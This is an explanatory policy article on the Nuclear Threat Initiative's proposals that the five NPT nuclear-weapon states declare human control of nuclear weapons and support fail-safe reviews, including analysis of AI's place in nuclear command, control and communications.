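# The Nuclear Threat Initiative's proposals on AI and nuclear risk for the five nuclear-weapon states

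## NTI, the five nuclear-weapon states and the meaning of human control

The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) is a non-profit organisation in Washington that works to prevent nuclear and biological catastrophe. Since 2021 it has urged governments with nuclear weapons to state publicly what role people will keep in their nuclear systems as artificial intelligence (AI) spreads into them, and to search those systems for failures that AI could cause. Three requests to governments recur in this debate, and a government could grant any one without the others. The first is for each nuclear-armed state to declare individually that humans will control its weapons. The second is for the five states that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) recognises as nuclear powers to declare this jointly. The third is for those five to issue a joint statement supporting fail-safe reviews, in which a state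 examines its own nuclear systems for ways a weapon could be used by accident, by mistake or without authority.

NTI began with Ted Turner, the founder of CNN. By NTI's account, Turner saw a television report in 2000 on how many nuclear weapons remained a decade after the Cold War, and approached Sam Nunn, a former chair of the Senate Armed Services Committee, and Charles Curtis, a former deputy energy secretary. According to Hall (2021), a scoping study first examined whether a private body could make any difference in a field that belongs mainly to governments. The three men announced the organisation in January 2001. Nunn ran it until 2017 and Ernest Moniz, a former US energy secretary, until November 2025, when Christine Wormuth, secretary of the Army from 2021 to 2025, became its third chief executive. Turner died in May 2026, as Lederer reported in *At a UN celebration for Ted Turner*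 (2026). Moniz remains on the board, which has since elected the investor Ray Rothrock to succeed Nunn as chair. Des Browne, a former British defence secretary who signed several of the appeals on nuclear risk, was vice chair from 2014 into 2026. Paul Dean leads the nuclear policy programme; NTI's *Paul Dean* page lists earlier posts as acting assistant secretary of state for arms control and as US commissioner on the body that implemented the New START treaty with Russia.

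NTI has no power to bind anyone, so it relies on persuasion. It publishes studies such as *Nuclear Security Implications of AI and Emerging Technologies* (Shaw, Williams and colleagues, 2025), which draws on interviews with 32 experts. Its leaders also sign joint statements with former ministers and officers from other countries, often through the Euro-Atlantic Security Leadership Group (EASLG), whose leaders have included Igor Ivanov, a former Russian foreign minister. NTI also holds unofficial dialogues, in which experts and former officials speak for themselves. According to its *2025 Impact Report* (2026), NTI ran workshops in 2025 with Indian, Pakistani and Chinese participants, and its delegation to Beijing also met serving officials of the foreign ministry and the Communist Party. NTI spent about $23.2 million that year, including $3.6 million on nuclear policy and $0.85 million on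 its programme on AI and emerging technology. It refuses money from the US government but accepts it from other governments, and its 2025 donors included the British foreign ministry, which is part of one of the five governments it lobbies.

### The five and their talks

China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States are called the P5 because they are the permanent members of the UN Security Council. They are also the five nuclear-weapon states under the NPT, in force since 1970. Article IX defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that made and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. China was the last of the five to do so, testing its first bomb in 1964. All other parties join as non-nuclear-weapon states and promise not to acquire nuclear weapons. Every party, including the five, undertakes to pursue negotiations on disarmament.

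Four other states have nuclear weapons: India, Pakistan and Israel, which never joined the treaty, and North Korea, which announced its withdrawal in 2003. A P5 statement would commit none of them, which is a gap. India and Pakistan fought for several days in May 2025, and Indian aircraft struck deep inside Pakistan (Perry World House, *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape*, 2026).

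The five are a natural audience for an appeal because they already meet. The P5 process, a series of regular talks among their governments on nuclear matters, dates from 2009 and grew out of the non-proliferation agenda. It has produced a shared glossary of nuclear terms. The leaders of the five have also signed a common text, declaring in January 2022 that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought. The NPT Review Conference, normally held every five years, gives them an occasion to speak to the rest of the treaty's members. The *Networks Statement on Nuclear Fail Safe* (2026), published by the Asia-Pacific Leadership Network (APLN) and co-convened by Browne, called on the five to issue a joint statement on fail-safe around the conference that opened in April 2026. It presented this as a way to reinforce the 2022 declaration.

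However, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from advanced technology, and the Strategic Foresight Group, a think-tank in Mumbai, found that AI was not on the agenda of the P5 process. *Framework for Responsible Use of AI in the Nuclear Domain*, a policy brief the Future of Life Institute published in February 2025, reports that some like-minded countries were discussing nuclear risks and some were separately discussing military AI, but the official talks among the five did not address the link between the two. The brief cites no document for this, but the two organisations were well placed to know, because it came out of an unofficial dialogue that ran from January 2022 to December 2024, with experts from all five countries and consultations with the five's disarmament ambassadors.

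The finding probably still held in mid-2026, though this is harder to establish. The Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*, last reviewed in July 2026, is the closest thing to a later check. It reports "no active discussions" among the major nuclear-armed states on how to put human control into practice and enforce it. That statement covers more forums than the P5 process but a narrower subject, since diplomats could raise AI in general terms without discussing enforcement. No public evidence contradicts the finding, but the five states hold much of their discussion in private.

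The Future of Life Institute and its partner proposed two ways to close the gap. Officials could add AI to the agenda of their existing talks and work up to a declaration, or the five leaders could issue a short statement on the primacy of humans and then tell their governments to work out the details. Either way, the result would be a joint declaration of human control, which the authors thought achievable because the five had already said similar things alone or in small groups. They were less hopeful about anything more demanding, because governments keep their algorithms and command systems secret, and inspectors can count missiles but have no comparable way to see what software does. They also listed a more basic obstacle, which was that each of the five governments was itself unclear about how AI might enter nuclear command.

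The wider setting has since worsened. New START, the last treaty limiting US and Russian strategic forces, expired in February 2026 without a successor, and the Review Conference that year ended without an agreed document. Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, nonetheless suggests that agreements on AI and nuclear weapons may have better prospects than those on other nuclear matters or on other uses of AI. The centre is basing a new project on that hope, which has yet to be tested.

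### From sensor to order

The principle that humans should control nuclear weapons applies to a long chain of people and machines, usually called nuclear command, control and communications (NC3). NC3 includes everything that warns of an attack, informs the decision to use nuclear weapons and carries the order. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (Shanahan, 2025) sets out the five functions that US doctrine assigns to nuclear command. Two of them, managing the forces and planning for their use, are continuous. The other three (monitoring the situation, making the decision and directing the forces) form the chain that matters in a crisis. Shanahan, a retired Air Force general who led the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, writes that the US Air Force alone owns more than a hundred NC3 systems.

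The chain starts with sensors. Satellites detect the heat of a rocket motor, and radars track the objects it launches. AI can help process the signals by separating faint traces from background noise. At the next step, warning, the system combines readings from many sensors and alerts its operators, and AI can do some of the combining. Both steps are already partly automated. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) notes that United States early-warning systems use semi-automated technology to detect and track possible launches. A government modernising such systems therefore has to decide how much further to automate them.

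Officers must then assess whether the warning is genuine, who launched and what the missiles are aimed at. A model trained to recognise attacks could speed this up, but it could also report an attack that is not happening. No nuclear war has taken place since 1945, so developers must train the model on simulated or synthetic examples. If a real situation differs from those examples, the model may keep running normally while its output becomes worthless. For this reason, the Future of Life Institute and the Strategic Foresight Group wanted any such model paired with another source of information, so that officers could compare the two.

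Public debate most easily overlooks the briefing stage. Before a president or prime minister decides, somebody must summarise the situation and lay out the options. Software could draft that summary, rank the options and estimate the consequences of each. The Future of Life Institute and its partner expected the staff who brief the leader to use AI even if every government kept it out of the launch decision, because they have to gather material extremely fast. The danger is automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily, which Shanahan expects to be worst when time is short and the evidence is ambiguous.

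If a state plans to launch on warning, before incoming missiles land, its leader may have only minutes to decide. In other crises, leaders may have days or weeks. Supporters of AI in warning systems can fairly argue that faster analysis gives leaders more time to think, if they use the time saved for that. If both sides use it to act sooner, neither gains time to think, and each has a reason to automate even more of the work.

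Once the decision is made, the order passes through the communications network to the crews of submarines, missiles and bombers. AI could in principle compose, authenticate or send this order. Shanahan considers automated launch one of the gravest risks, but also well understood and relatively easy to forbid. One practical safeguard in the 2025 framework is an air gap, which completely separates the systems that carry the launch command from those that provide warning and advice, so that an error in the latter cannot pass straight to the weapons.

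All this assumes that AI is openly added to NC3, but much of what a leader learns in a crisis comes from outside it, from ordinary intelligence and from conventional forces and their sensors. An image-recognition program that labels vehicles in surveillance footage, or a language model that an analyst used for a routine report, may shape a nuclear briefing without anyone at the briefing knowing. Shanahan therefore wants analysts to disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that support nuclear options.

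Sources disagree to some extent about how far AI has been integrated into nuclear weapons systems. In September 2025 Shanahan saw no evidence that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into NC3 or its formal decision procedures. Yet the same article quotes the head of US Strategic Command, who told senators in March 2025 that the command would use AI and machine learning "to enable and accelerate decision-making". A year later NTI stated in *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* that integration was under way. Part of the disagreement may be over what counts as a nuclear system, and secrecy makes it hard for outsiders to settle the rest.

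### In the loop, on the loop and full automation

The phrase "human in the loop" comes from the debate about autonomous weapons in general. The Arms Control Association traces its definition to a 2012 US Defense Department text, under which a human is in the loop if the weapon system requires an operator to select specific targets and authorise an attack on them. A human on the loop supervises and can stop an automated action, but the system can proceed without that person's input. Under full automation, no human has either role.

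In the nuclear chain, the difference is clearest when an assessment could lead to an order. Suppose software has classified a set of tracks as an incoming attack and prepared a response. With a human in the loop, the response needs the leader's authorisation, so nothing is launched if the leader hesitates or cannot be reached. With a human on the loop, the order goes out unless someone intervenes in time, so hesitation could lead to a launch. A fully automated system would send the order without giving anyone a chance to intervene.

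But the terms describe control over a particular action, and the chain contains many actions. A state can keep a human in the loop for the launch order while the detection software upstream runs without one. A leader with three minutes to decide and only a machine-written summary to go on also counts as in the loop. This is roughly why Shaw and colleagues say that a human in the loop may be "necessary but insufficient". The meaning of a government's promise of human control therefore depends on which actions it covers. Some promises made so far mention only the decision to use nuclear weapons, while others also mention the actions that inform it. The nuclear-armed states have not agreed on definitions that would settle what human control must cover.

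In January 2021 the US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress had set up to advise on AI and defence, proposed an early and influential version of the promise. It recommended that key states affirm as their policy that "only human beings can authorize employment of nuclear weapons". Shaw and colleagues credit the Commission with drawing the attention of Congress and the executive branch to the human in the loop. The wording covers only authorisation, the decision link of the chain, so a state could adopt it in full and still leave detection, assessment and the drafting of options to software. The Commission also wanted the United States to hold separate bilateral talks with Russia and China on how AI affects crisis stability. The Arms Control Association's summary of these recommendations contains no call for a joint declaration by the five.

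## 2021–2024: the first NTI study and the states' declarations of human control

In August 2021 NTI published its first study devoted to AI in nuclear weapons, *Assessing and Managing the Benefits and Risks of Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear-Weapon Systems*. Its lead author, Jill Hruby, had directed Sandia National Laboratories, one of the US nuclear weapons laboratories, and had left NTI a month earlier to become under secretary for nuclear security at the Department of Energy. Her co-author, M. Nina Miller, was a doctoral student at MIT and a former NTI intern. Hruby and Miller (2021) wrote for themselves, not for NTI's board, but NTI later took up their request that each nuclear-armed state declare what role people will keep.

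The first NTI study examined uses of AI that seemed possible within ten years. Most were hypothetical, since governments disclose little about such systems. The study concluded that AI in nuclear weapons is "neither all good or all bad", because its effects depend on what the software does and on relations between the states concerned.

They were less consistent about whether adoption is inevitable. In their summary, it appears inevitable because states are renewing their arsenals while the technology improves, and will use it wherever they think the benefits outweigh the risks. In the recommendations, adoption is only likely, "in the absence of policy decisions to the contrary". The weaker claim is easier to defend and fits better with asking for declarations, which would be pointless if no policy could change the outcome.

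### Five uses of AI

Hruby and Miller distinguish software that follows rules written by people from machine learning, in which a program infers patterns from data. Rule-based software fails when it meets a case for which nobody wrote a rule. Machine learning has more weaknesses than its trouble with unfamiliar situations: an enemy can corrupt the training data or feed the system false signals, and even the designers may be unable to explain a result. How much this matters depends on the use:

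| Use | Benefit | Technical risk | Effect on strategic stability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliable communication | Detects cyberattacks and reroutes messages around damage | Lowest of the five | Probably stabilising |
| Decision support | Gives leaders a fuller picture and clearer options for avoiding escalation | Relatively low, with careful introduction | Probably stabilising |
| Early warning | Combines sensor data faster and helps tell real missiles from decoys | Significant, because real training data are scarce | Probably stabilising with existing sensors, possibly very destabilising with advanced ones |
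| Automated retaliatory launch | Makes retaliation more certain if an attack kills the leadership | Highest of all uses in NC3 | Most destabilising use in NC3 |
| Fully autonomous nuclear weapons | Evade defences and could pursue moving targets | High, because the technology is immature | Destabilising, because opponents cannot predict the weapon's behaviour |

Early warning is the hardest to judge. A leader facing an attack by intercontinental missiles has about 15 minutes to decide, and software that analyses existing satellite and radar data faster leaves more of that time for the decision. But the United States was also considering adding many more satellites to track hypersonic missiles, which manoeuvre in flight and which ground radars detect late. People could not process that much data unaided. Russia says it wants such missiles to get past American missile defences, so it would probably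 see a network that can track them as a step towards shooting them down. If similar satellites could find mobile launchers before they fired, China and North Korea, which rely on those launchers to survive a first strike, might build more missiles or plan to fire them sooner.

The favourable rating for decision support is open to doubt. Hruby and Miller themselves warn that flawed analysis could pass from conventional command systems into nuclear ones, and that staff would need training to resist automation bias. A program that lays out a president's options is also very close to the decision. The rating depends on states introducing such programs carefully, which outsiders cannot check.

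Hruby and Miller reject automated retaliation much more firmly, seeing no good reason "why a nuclear war would be better fought at machine speed". They explain that a state might want it because its leader might die before giving an order, its missiles might not survive a first strike, or its generals might believe that war has become too fast for people. The Soviet Union deployed a partly automated system, Perimeter, in 1986. If its sensors detected nuclear explosions on Soviet territory and it lost contact with the leadership, it passed the authority to launch to duty officers in a bunker, who would decide whether to use it. Two American military educators, Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, have argued that the United States needs an AI-based system with responses decided in advance.

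No fully autonomous nuclear weapon existed in 2021. The closest candidates were two Russian projects, the underwater drone Poseidon and the cruise missile Burevestnik. Hruby and Miller thought Poseidon was probably only semi-autonomous. They favoured a ban on full autonomy until the technology was better understood, possibly with exceptions for partial autonomy.

### The recommendations of 2021

Hruby and Miller recommended that the US national security establishment prioritize research on low-risk uses of AI and on fail-safe protocols, publish it where secrecy allowed, and encourage other nuclear-armed states to do the same. They also called for international talks among experts and military officers, which might start with easier subjects such as guarding nuclear sites and could lead to common testing standards or agreed limits on AI. Their third recommendation, suggested by the nuclear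 policy experts Jessica Cox and Heather Williams, was that the P5 make emerging technology, including AI, a permanent item on their annual agenda.

The remaining recommendation was that each state with nuclear weapons declare what role its human operators have, what limits it places on AI, or both. Hruby and Miller offered three sample declarations. In the simplest, a state promises that nuclear use will always require human authorisation, which is essentially the formula of the US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence. In another, it promises not to develop fully autonomous nuclear weapons. In the most original, it promises that AI supporting decisions within NC3 will always offer non-nuclear responses alongside nuclear ones. That would limit what software may present to a leader, and none of the government declarations discussed below goes that far.

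All of this was a request to states individually. Hruby and Miller did not ask the five to declare human control jointly.

### The joint statement of January 2022

Meanwhile, in mid-2021, NTI's leaders Browne, Moniz and Nunn signed an appeal asking the five heads of government to affirm jointly that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought. Presidents Biden and Putin had just reaffirmed this principle, and Putin and Xi had done so twelve days later. Leaders of the EASLG, the European Leadership Network, the APLN and The Elders, a group of former statesmen and stateswomen, also signed the appeal. The text, which NTI published as *Leadership Groups Call on China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and United States*, does not mention AI and refers only to "new technologies" that leave leaders less time to decide.

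On 3 January 2022, the five nuclear-weapon states issued a joint statement affirming that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought." They called avoiding war among themselves and reducing strategic risks their foremost responsibilities (China Daily, *Joint statement of the leaders of the five Nuclear-Weapon States*, 2022). The statement did not mention AI or promise human control of nuclear weapons. As of October 2025, the five had still made no formal high-level declaration on human control, according to *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* (Su, Wan and colleagues, 2025), a report from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute.

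Moniz and Nunn (2022), in *Statement from Ernest J. Moniz and Sam Nunn on P5 Statement*, noted that the five states had never before affirmed the principle together, and asked leaders to follow it with action. They wanted stronger safeguards ("fail-safe") against unauthorised, inadvertent or mistaken use, more dialogue, a smaller role for nuclear weapons in national doctrine, and further cuts, starting with a successor to New START, but did not include AI among these measures. The Euro-Atlantic Security Leadership Group (2022) welcomed the P5 statement four days after its release, again mentioning new technologies and the loss of decision time.

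The episode gives some support to both sides of the argument about declarations. The P5 jointly adopted a sentence within seven months of two leaders repeating it in June 2021, which suggests that the five can agree on something short. But the joint sentence did not stop Putin and other Russian officials from making nuclear threats during the war that followed Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022.

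### Two promises of human control

Governments began to make their own promises about AI later in 2022. In June the British government said it would maintain "human political control" of its nuclear weapons at all times, whatever AI its strategic systems used, and urged other nuclear-weapon states to make similar commitments. In August, Britain, France and the United States submitted a working paper to the NPT Review Conference. The Arms Control Association quotes their commitment to keep "human control and involvement" for "all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use.

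China and Russia had not made such a declaration. In 2024 Paul Dean, then a State Department official and now head of NTI's nuclear policy programme, said publicly that the United States would welcome a similar statement from both. Thubron's *US seeks assurance from China and Russia* quotes him as adding that it would be "very welcome in a P5 context". Dean was mainly asking the two governments to match what the other three had already said, but his remark shows that a US official was thinking of the five as a group two years before the appeals of 2026.

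In November 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". This was a new step for China, as Hruby and Miller had found no public Chinese policy on human supervision of AI in nuclear systems in 2021. However, the statement covered only the decision itself, while the three Western governments had also covered the actions that inform and carry out that decision.

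A false alarm illustrates the difference. A satellite could record sunlight reflected from clouds, and an AI system could classify the signal as a launch of several missiles. A president who believed the report might then order retaliation.

This does not breach the Biden–Xi text. A person made the decision, and the two leaders affirmed no more than that.

Under the August 2022 wording, whether the government kept its commitment depends on how the satellite's report reached the president. The report was clearly critical to informing the decision, so people had to control and take part in producing it. The government broke its commitment if software sent the report straight to the president, but kept it if a duty officer compared the report with radar data and approved it by mistake, even though the government then launched its missiles on a false report. Both texts cover who takes part in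 the process, but neither includes a promise that the information will be correct.

In an intermediate case, an officer could have stopped the report but did not need to approve it. In February 2020 General Terrence O'Shaughnessy, then head of US Northern Command, told Congress that he favoured this arrangement, called a human on the loop, for detecting missiles because it is faster. A commitment to "control and involvement" might allow this arrangement. The Biden administration's Nuclear Posture Review of October 2022 makes a nearly identical commitment, but requires a human "in the loop" for the same actions, which seems to rule out a human on the loop. Congress's defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2025 instead requires "positive human actions" in executing the president's decisions and leaves out the actions that inform them.

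The broader wording would also require different things of different states. According to Hruby and Miller, analysts in the United States check a satellite alert before it goes to the leadership. In Russia, the automated warning goes directly to the leadership, while an officer reports through a separate channel and can argue for blocking it.

This difference matters because people have stopped false alarms at this stage. In 1983 a partly automated Soviet system reported incoming American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged that the computer was wrong and did not pass the warning up. A state could give Petrov's job to software without breaching the Biden–Xi text, but the 2022 wording would require at least some human control over that job.

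The narrower text has the advantage that China accepted it. A 2024 summit in South Korea on responsible military AI repeated the broader one in its closing document, which Pakistan and the three Western powers endorsed. Russia remained the exception among the five. In December 2024 it told the UN that human control was an important constraint on weapons with AI in general, but it opposed using terms such as "meaningful human control" in international agreements, arguing that international law does not define them. The same month, the commander of its Strategic Rocket Forces said that replacing people in the decision to use nuclear weapons was "currently impractical". Russia did not make a more specific declaration until 2026.

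### Objections to the declarations

Russia's complaint about definitions has some merit, whatever its motive. Su and colleagues found that each country understands human control differently. It may mean a human in the loop, a human on the loop or something else. They also found that the nuclear-armed states had not fully specified which actions count as critical to informing a decision. They cite experts who consider such commitments "little more than an illusion of safety" without benchmarks and rules to support them.

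More detail is possible, because governments have already discussed it for conventional weapons. A 2024 UN report summarised what many states thought a human operator needs, including enough information about the weapon and its surroundings, and the ability to limit its targets and duration of use and to interrupt it or switch it off. A nuclear version could specify, for example, that an officer must have access to the raw sensor data and the authority to hold back a warning. But Su and colleagues report that for conventional weapons the United States prefers to speak of human judgement and sets a lower standard than for nuclear ones, so the nuclear-armed states could not simply copy an agreed text.

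According to Su and colleagues, officials from some governments without nuclear weapons have said in private meetings that emphasising human control might make a human decision to use nuclear weapons seem legitimate. The United States left the commitment to human control out of its 2023 political declaration on military AI when it sought other countries' support.

Verification is a bigger problem than definition, because better drafting cannot solve it. Inspectors who cannot see what software does also cannot tell whether an officer checks its reports or simply approves them all. Hruby and Miller preferred a complete ban on autonomous nuclear weapons partly because they thought it would probably be easier to verify than a rule that allowed weapons a state could recall in flight. Su and colleagues also suggest such a ban, but warn that it might have to cover every platform able to carry nuclear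 weapons, because otherwise states could label theirs conventional.

States might also benefit from breaking their promise of human control. In *Delegating Destruction*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) start from the problem that a nuclear threat against another nuclear power is hard to believe, since a state that carried it out would invite its own destruction. A leader who hands the launch decision to a computer removes some of that doubt, much as a driver in a game of chicken might throw away the steering wheel.

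They tested this with a scenario set in 2030. Russia has invaded Estonia, and Putin threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon at NATO targets if the alliance uses missiles or strike aircraft against his forces there. In one version Putin decides whether to launch, and in the other an AI system will launch automatically when Russian sensors detect such an attack. In both, British and American intelligence have confirmed the order.

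The first experiment, in September 2023, involved 800 British citizens. Compared with those who read the other version, those who read about the automated threat put the chance of Russian nuclear use about 12 percentage points higher and thought an accidental launch more likely, by about 13 points. They were also more likely to strongly oppose defying the threat (20% against 10.9%). The second experiment, with about 1,060 people in February 2024, used milder wording that no longer stressed that a computer would decide instead of Putin. The automated threat was again more credible, but its effect on willingness to defy Russia was no longer statistically significant.

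In the third experiment, in October 2024, 117 members of the British Parliament each read both versions. Their support for defying the threat was about nine points lower when it was automated, yet they put the chance of Russian nuclear use at about 39% either way. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the MPs may have been less sure of their estimate for the automated system, or may have thought that backing down from an automated threat would be easier to justify to voters.

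These results are real but modest. In *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, an essay for a wider audience published in August 2026, Schwartz and Horowitz write that automation made the threats more credible and respondents more willing to back down, but only the first of the three experiments clearly showed both effects. In the journal article, they acknowledge that the MPs' answers on credibility suggest a somewhat limited incentive to automate. The experiments also removed the uncertainty of a real crisis, in which a government would have to ask whether the automated system existed and was switched on. That would be as hard to verify as a promise of human control.

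A declaration might be more useful against this danger than against a badly designed warning system. An automated threat works only if the other side knows about it, so a state that had promised human control would have to contradict that promise in public, or at least hint that it had broken it. But the state could automate the checking of satellite data without anyone outside noticing. The wording is again the weak point, because the Biden–Xi text does not specify when the human decision must take place. A leader who switched on an automated system could claim to have made the decision at that moment.

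Defenders of the declarations do not claim that the declarations settle such questions. The Arms Control Association calls them "meaningful first steps". Hruby and Miller expected declarations to reduce suspicion even about low-risk uses such as cybersecurity, because a rival's fears can be destabilising even when they are mistaken. Su and colleagues think the five states have broadly accepted human control as an "implicit norm", and want them to confirm it explicitly. Perry World House thinks international concern about AI has already led to modest progress on nuclear risk.

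The case for a first norm is strongest if governments treat it as a starting point. A public promise gives legislators, allies and rival governments a text to quote when they ask how a particular system complies, and gives officials a reason to work out the answer before a crisis. How much this helps depends on what the promise covers. The August 2022 wording gives them grounds to ask about the satellite software, the duty officer and the briefing, whereas under the Biden–Xi wording a government can simply answer that the president decides.

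## 2022–2025: fail-safe reviews and the limits of a human in the loop

NTI's proposed fail-safe reviews address the problem that a government can promise human control without knowing whether its own systems support it. The proposal slightly predates NTI's work on AI. In March 2020, in remarks for the fiftieth anniversary of the NPT, Nunn proposed that nuclear-armed states review their own weapons and command systems. The idea grew out of an American review completed in 1992 and two NTI reports on cyberattacks against nuclear systems, according to the Asia-Pacific Leadership Network's *Global Nuclear Fail-Safe*. NTI's early texts on fail-safe reviews mostly mention cyber threats, and AI became prominent in later ones.

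### What a review examines

In engineering, a system is fail-safe if it ends up in a harmless state when part of it breaks. In *Guarding the unthinkable*, a policy brief for the European Leadership Network, Berghofer (2025) finds one of the first nuclear uses of the term in a 1958 memorandum by the US Air Force's chief of staff. Bombers could take off on an alert, but would turn back unless they received a specific further order to continue to their targets.

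NTI's *Advancing Nuclear Fail-Safe Reviews* gives present-day examples of fail-safe measures: coded devices that crews must activate before firing a weapon, switches that prevent detonation even if other safety steps fail, and a rule that no single person can launch or detonate a weapon. A review checks whether such safeguards still work and whether new threats can get round them. NTI wants the reviews to be comprehensive, periodic and independent, although each state would organise its own. Each review would produce a report, mostly secret, recommending changes to equipment, procedures or policy.

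Zhu (2024), in *Nuclear Fail-Safe*, describes three kinds of risk: unauthorised use through terrorism or sabotage, inadvertent use through technical failure or staff breaking the rules, and mistaken use, when leaders act on a false alarm or a miscalculation. Zhu, who directs American studies at the Grandview Institution, a Chinese think-tank, also explains why written safeguards are not enough. In August 2007 a US bomber flew from North Dakota to Louisiana with six cruise missiles mistakenly fitted with nuclear warheads instead of inert ones. The plane had stood for about nine hours without a special guard before anyone noticed. In many such incidents, Zhu writes, several people in a row had skipped checks to save work. A review therefore has to examine what staff do in practice.

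It is less clear how far a review should go into policy. In *Avoiding Nuclear War Through Nuclear Failsafe*, Andreasen (2024) includes among the possible safeguards a no-first-use policy and limits on the president's sole authority to order the use of nuclear weapons. Zhu also treats China's no-first-use policy as a safeguard, because it lets China keep its forces on low alert and gives leaders more time. This matters for AI because better software might produce fewer false warnings, but a change of policy could remove the need to act on them within minutes. Governments will probably be more willing to let outsiders inspect the locks on their weapons than review their strategy.

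### The two American reviews

Only the United States is known to have carried out comprehensive reviews of this kind. It has done two, the first from 1990 to 1992. Dick Cheney, then secretary of defense, chartered an advisory committee with Nunn's strong support, and Jeane Kirkpatrick, a former ambassador to the UN, chaired it. According to NTI's *Summary of the 1992 Final Report of the Federal Advisory Committee* (2026), the committee tried to stay independent by taking briefings from authorities outside government, using red teams to challenge its work and taking account of dissent. Berghofer calls the reviewers in both reviews "semi-independent". They had access to classified information but were not part of the nuclear enterprise.

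The committee had to test whether the command system would prevent any unauthorised use and whether it would carry out an authorised order reliably and on time. These requirements can conflict. A coded lock that stops a rogue submarine crew could also stop a crew that has a genuine order but has not received the code. A fail-safe review is therefore also a review of whether the weapons will work, and some of its recommendations may make an arsenal more usable.

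Andreasen, who worked on arms control at the National Security Council in the 1990s, says the first review led to more than 50 steps. The public can trace very few of them because the government has released only a redacted report. NTI found compelling evidence for one, the addition of coded control devices to ballistic missile submarines, which secondary sources say the Navy completed in 1996 or 1997. It also found at least one public statement that the Pentagon had clarified some procedures for emergency messages to the nuclear forces. The committee examined devices that would destroy a missile after launch, but little public information exists on what it recommended or whether anyone acted on it.

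Congress ordered the second review in section 1644 of the *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2022*, which became law on 27 December 2021. The section required the secretary of defense to provide for an independent review similar to the first. The Biden administration's Nuclear Posture Review of October 2022 said the review would cover the weapons, NC3, and the systems that warn of an attack and assess it. NTI had lobbied for the law and wanted more than a technical inspection. Its fact sheet *The Fail-Safe Review* recommended significant input from private companies and scientists, proposals for steps with other nuclear-armed countries, and oversight by Congress.

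The review ended in 2024, and its findings are secret. It is slightly uncertain whether Congress has heard them. Berghofer assumed in October 2025 that it had not, but NTI states on its project page, updated in 2026, that Congress received a briefing. NTI is the better source because it worked with Congress on the law, while Berghofer was inferring. Both may have been right, since the briefing may have taken place after Berghofer wrote. When Berghofer wrote, the Trump administration had made no public statement about the review or carrying out its recommendations.

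It is also unclear how closely the reviewers looked at AI. The law justified a new review by citing threats in "the cyber, space, and information warfare domains" that had arisen over three decades. AI could fall under any of these, but the phrase does not require reviewers to examine machine-learning models.

### Asking other states to follow

In February 2023, at the Munich Security Conference, the EASLG called on all nuclear-armed states to conduct their own reviews, but did not yet ask the five for a joint statement. A few weeks later, Browne asked the British government in the House of Lords whether it would conduct a review, as the United States was doing. Hansard's *Nuclear Weapons* (2023) records the answer of the defence minister, Baroness Goldie. She had "absolute confidence" in the safety, security and reliability of the British deterrent, and for reasons of national security would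 not discuss in detail how the government checked it. She also noted that the previous American review dated from 1991, so such reviews were hardly regular practice in the United States either.

Lord Reid, a former defence secretary, then said that people had prevented catastrophe in the past by overriding machines, and that growing reliance on autonomous systems was eroding their ability to do so. Goldie replied by repeating Britain's 2022 promise of human political control. That promise is about who decides, and it does not answer Reid's question of whether the people in the system would still be able to catch its mistakes, which a review would examine.

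Goldie may have been right that Britain already does much of this work. Berghofer points to a secretive group in the Ministry of Defence that appears to audit the deterrent's vulnerabilities. France publishes more than Britain does. Its Defence Code describes how it separates the chain for securing the weapons from the chain for using them, and its government reports to parliament on these controls. But French officials tend to avoid the term "fail-safe" because they regard their system as specific to France. The term is also hard to translate into Chinese or Russian, so Berghofer suggests that the P5 start with a glossary of what each state means by it.

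From May 2024, NTI supported the Asia-Pacific Leadership Network and the European Leadership Network in holding workshops on the subject with non-governmental partners in China, India, Pakistan, France and the United Kingdom. Some officials also took part, according to NTI. The networks published an agreed summary of each meeting. They held no workshop in Russia, although Ivanov, the former Russian foreign minister, had helped to lead the 2023 appeal, and the European Leadership Network's *Nuclear Fail-Safe Review* project lists Moscow among the capitals it is meant to inform.

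Zhu's article gives some idea of how China might view the proposal. Zhu supports regular internal reviews and thinks China would welcome hearing about the American experience, and might offer its own views in return if it did not feel pressured. Zhu also names the P5 as a possible forum for later cooperation. This is encouraging, but it is one expert's opinion, and no government has publicly announced a review as a result of the workshops. The workshops did supply material for the February 2026 appeal to the five states.

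### Why a human in the loop may not be enough

NTI's November 2025 study also dealt with the limits of human control, but it focused more on what an adversary could do with commercial technology from outside a state's nuclear systems. Much of the earlier debate had been about what a state should let AI do inside its own systems. Shaw and colleagues asked 32 interviewees six questions, mainly about how AI and other new technologies, in combination, could make nuclear use more or less likely, and what governments and others should do about it. They reported the range of answers and did not seek a consensus.

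That shift explains the phrase "necessary but insufficient". Human control keeps the decision with people, so an adversary who wants to influence it has a reason to target them or what they know. A state could ban AI from its entire NC3 system and still face this problem.

One vulnerability is the information that reaches a leader. In the United States, the president alone can order nuclear use. Interviewees feared that an adversary could combine cyberattacks, corrupted data, forged audio or video and false media stories to distort the president's picture of events. The president might then retaliate against an attack that is not happening, doubt a real warning, or doubt that American forces are ready and loyal. In the study's words, the fear is of "good decisions based on bad information". Fabricated evidence is harder to guard against than an accidental false alarm, because checking one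 sensor against another helps a duty officer less if an adversary has tampered with both.

A state's own language models could add to the problem. They can produce detailed, polished briefings in an instant, and one interviewee worried that a president would take the polish as a sign that experienced staff had already weighed the contents. Most presidents have never faced a nuclear decision, and some may never have rehearsed one. They would also be under extreme time pressure, choosing from options that others had prepared in advance and that an adversary might be able to predict.

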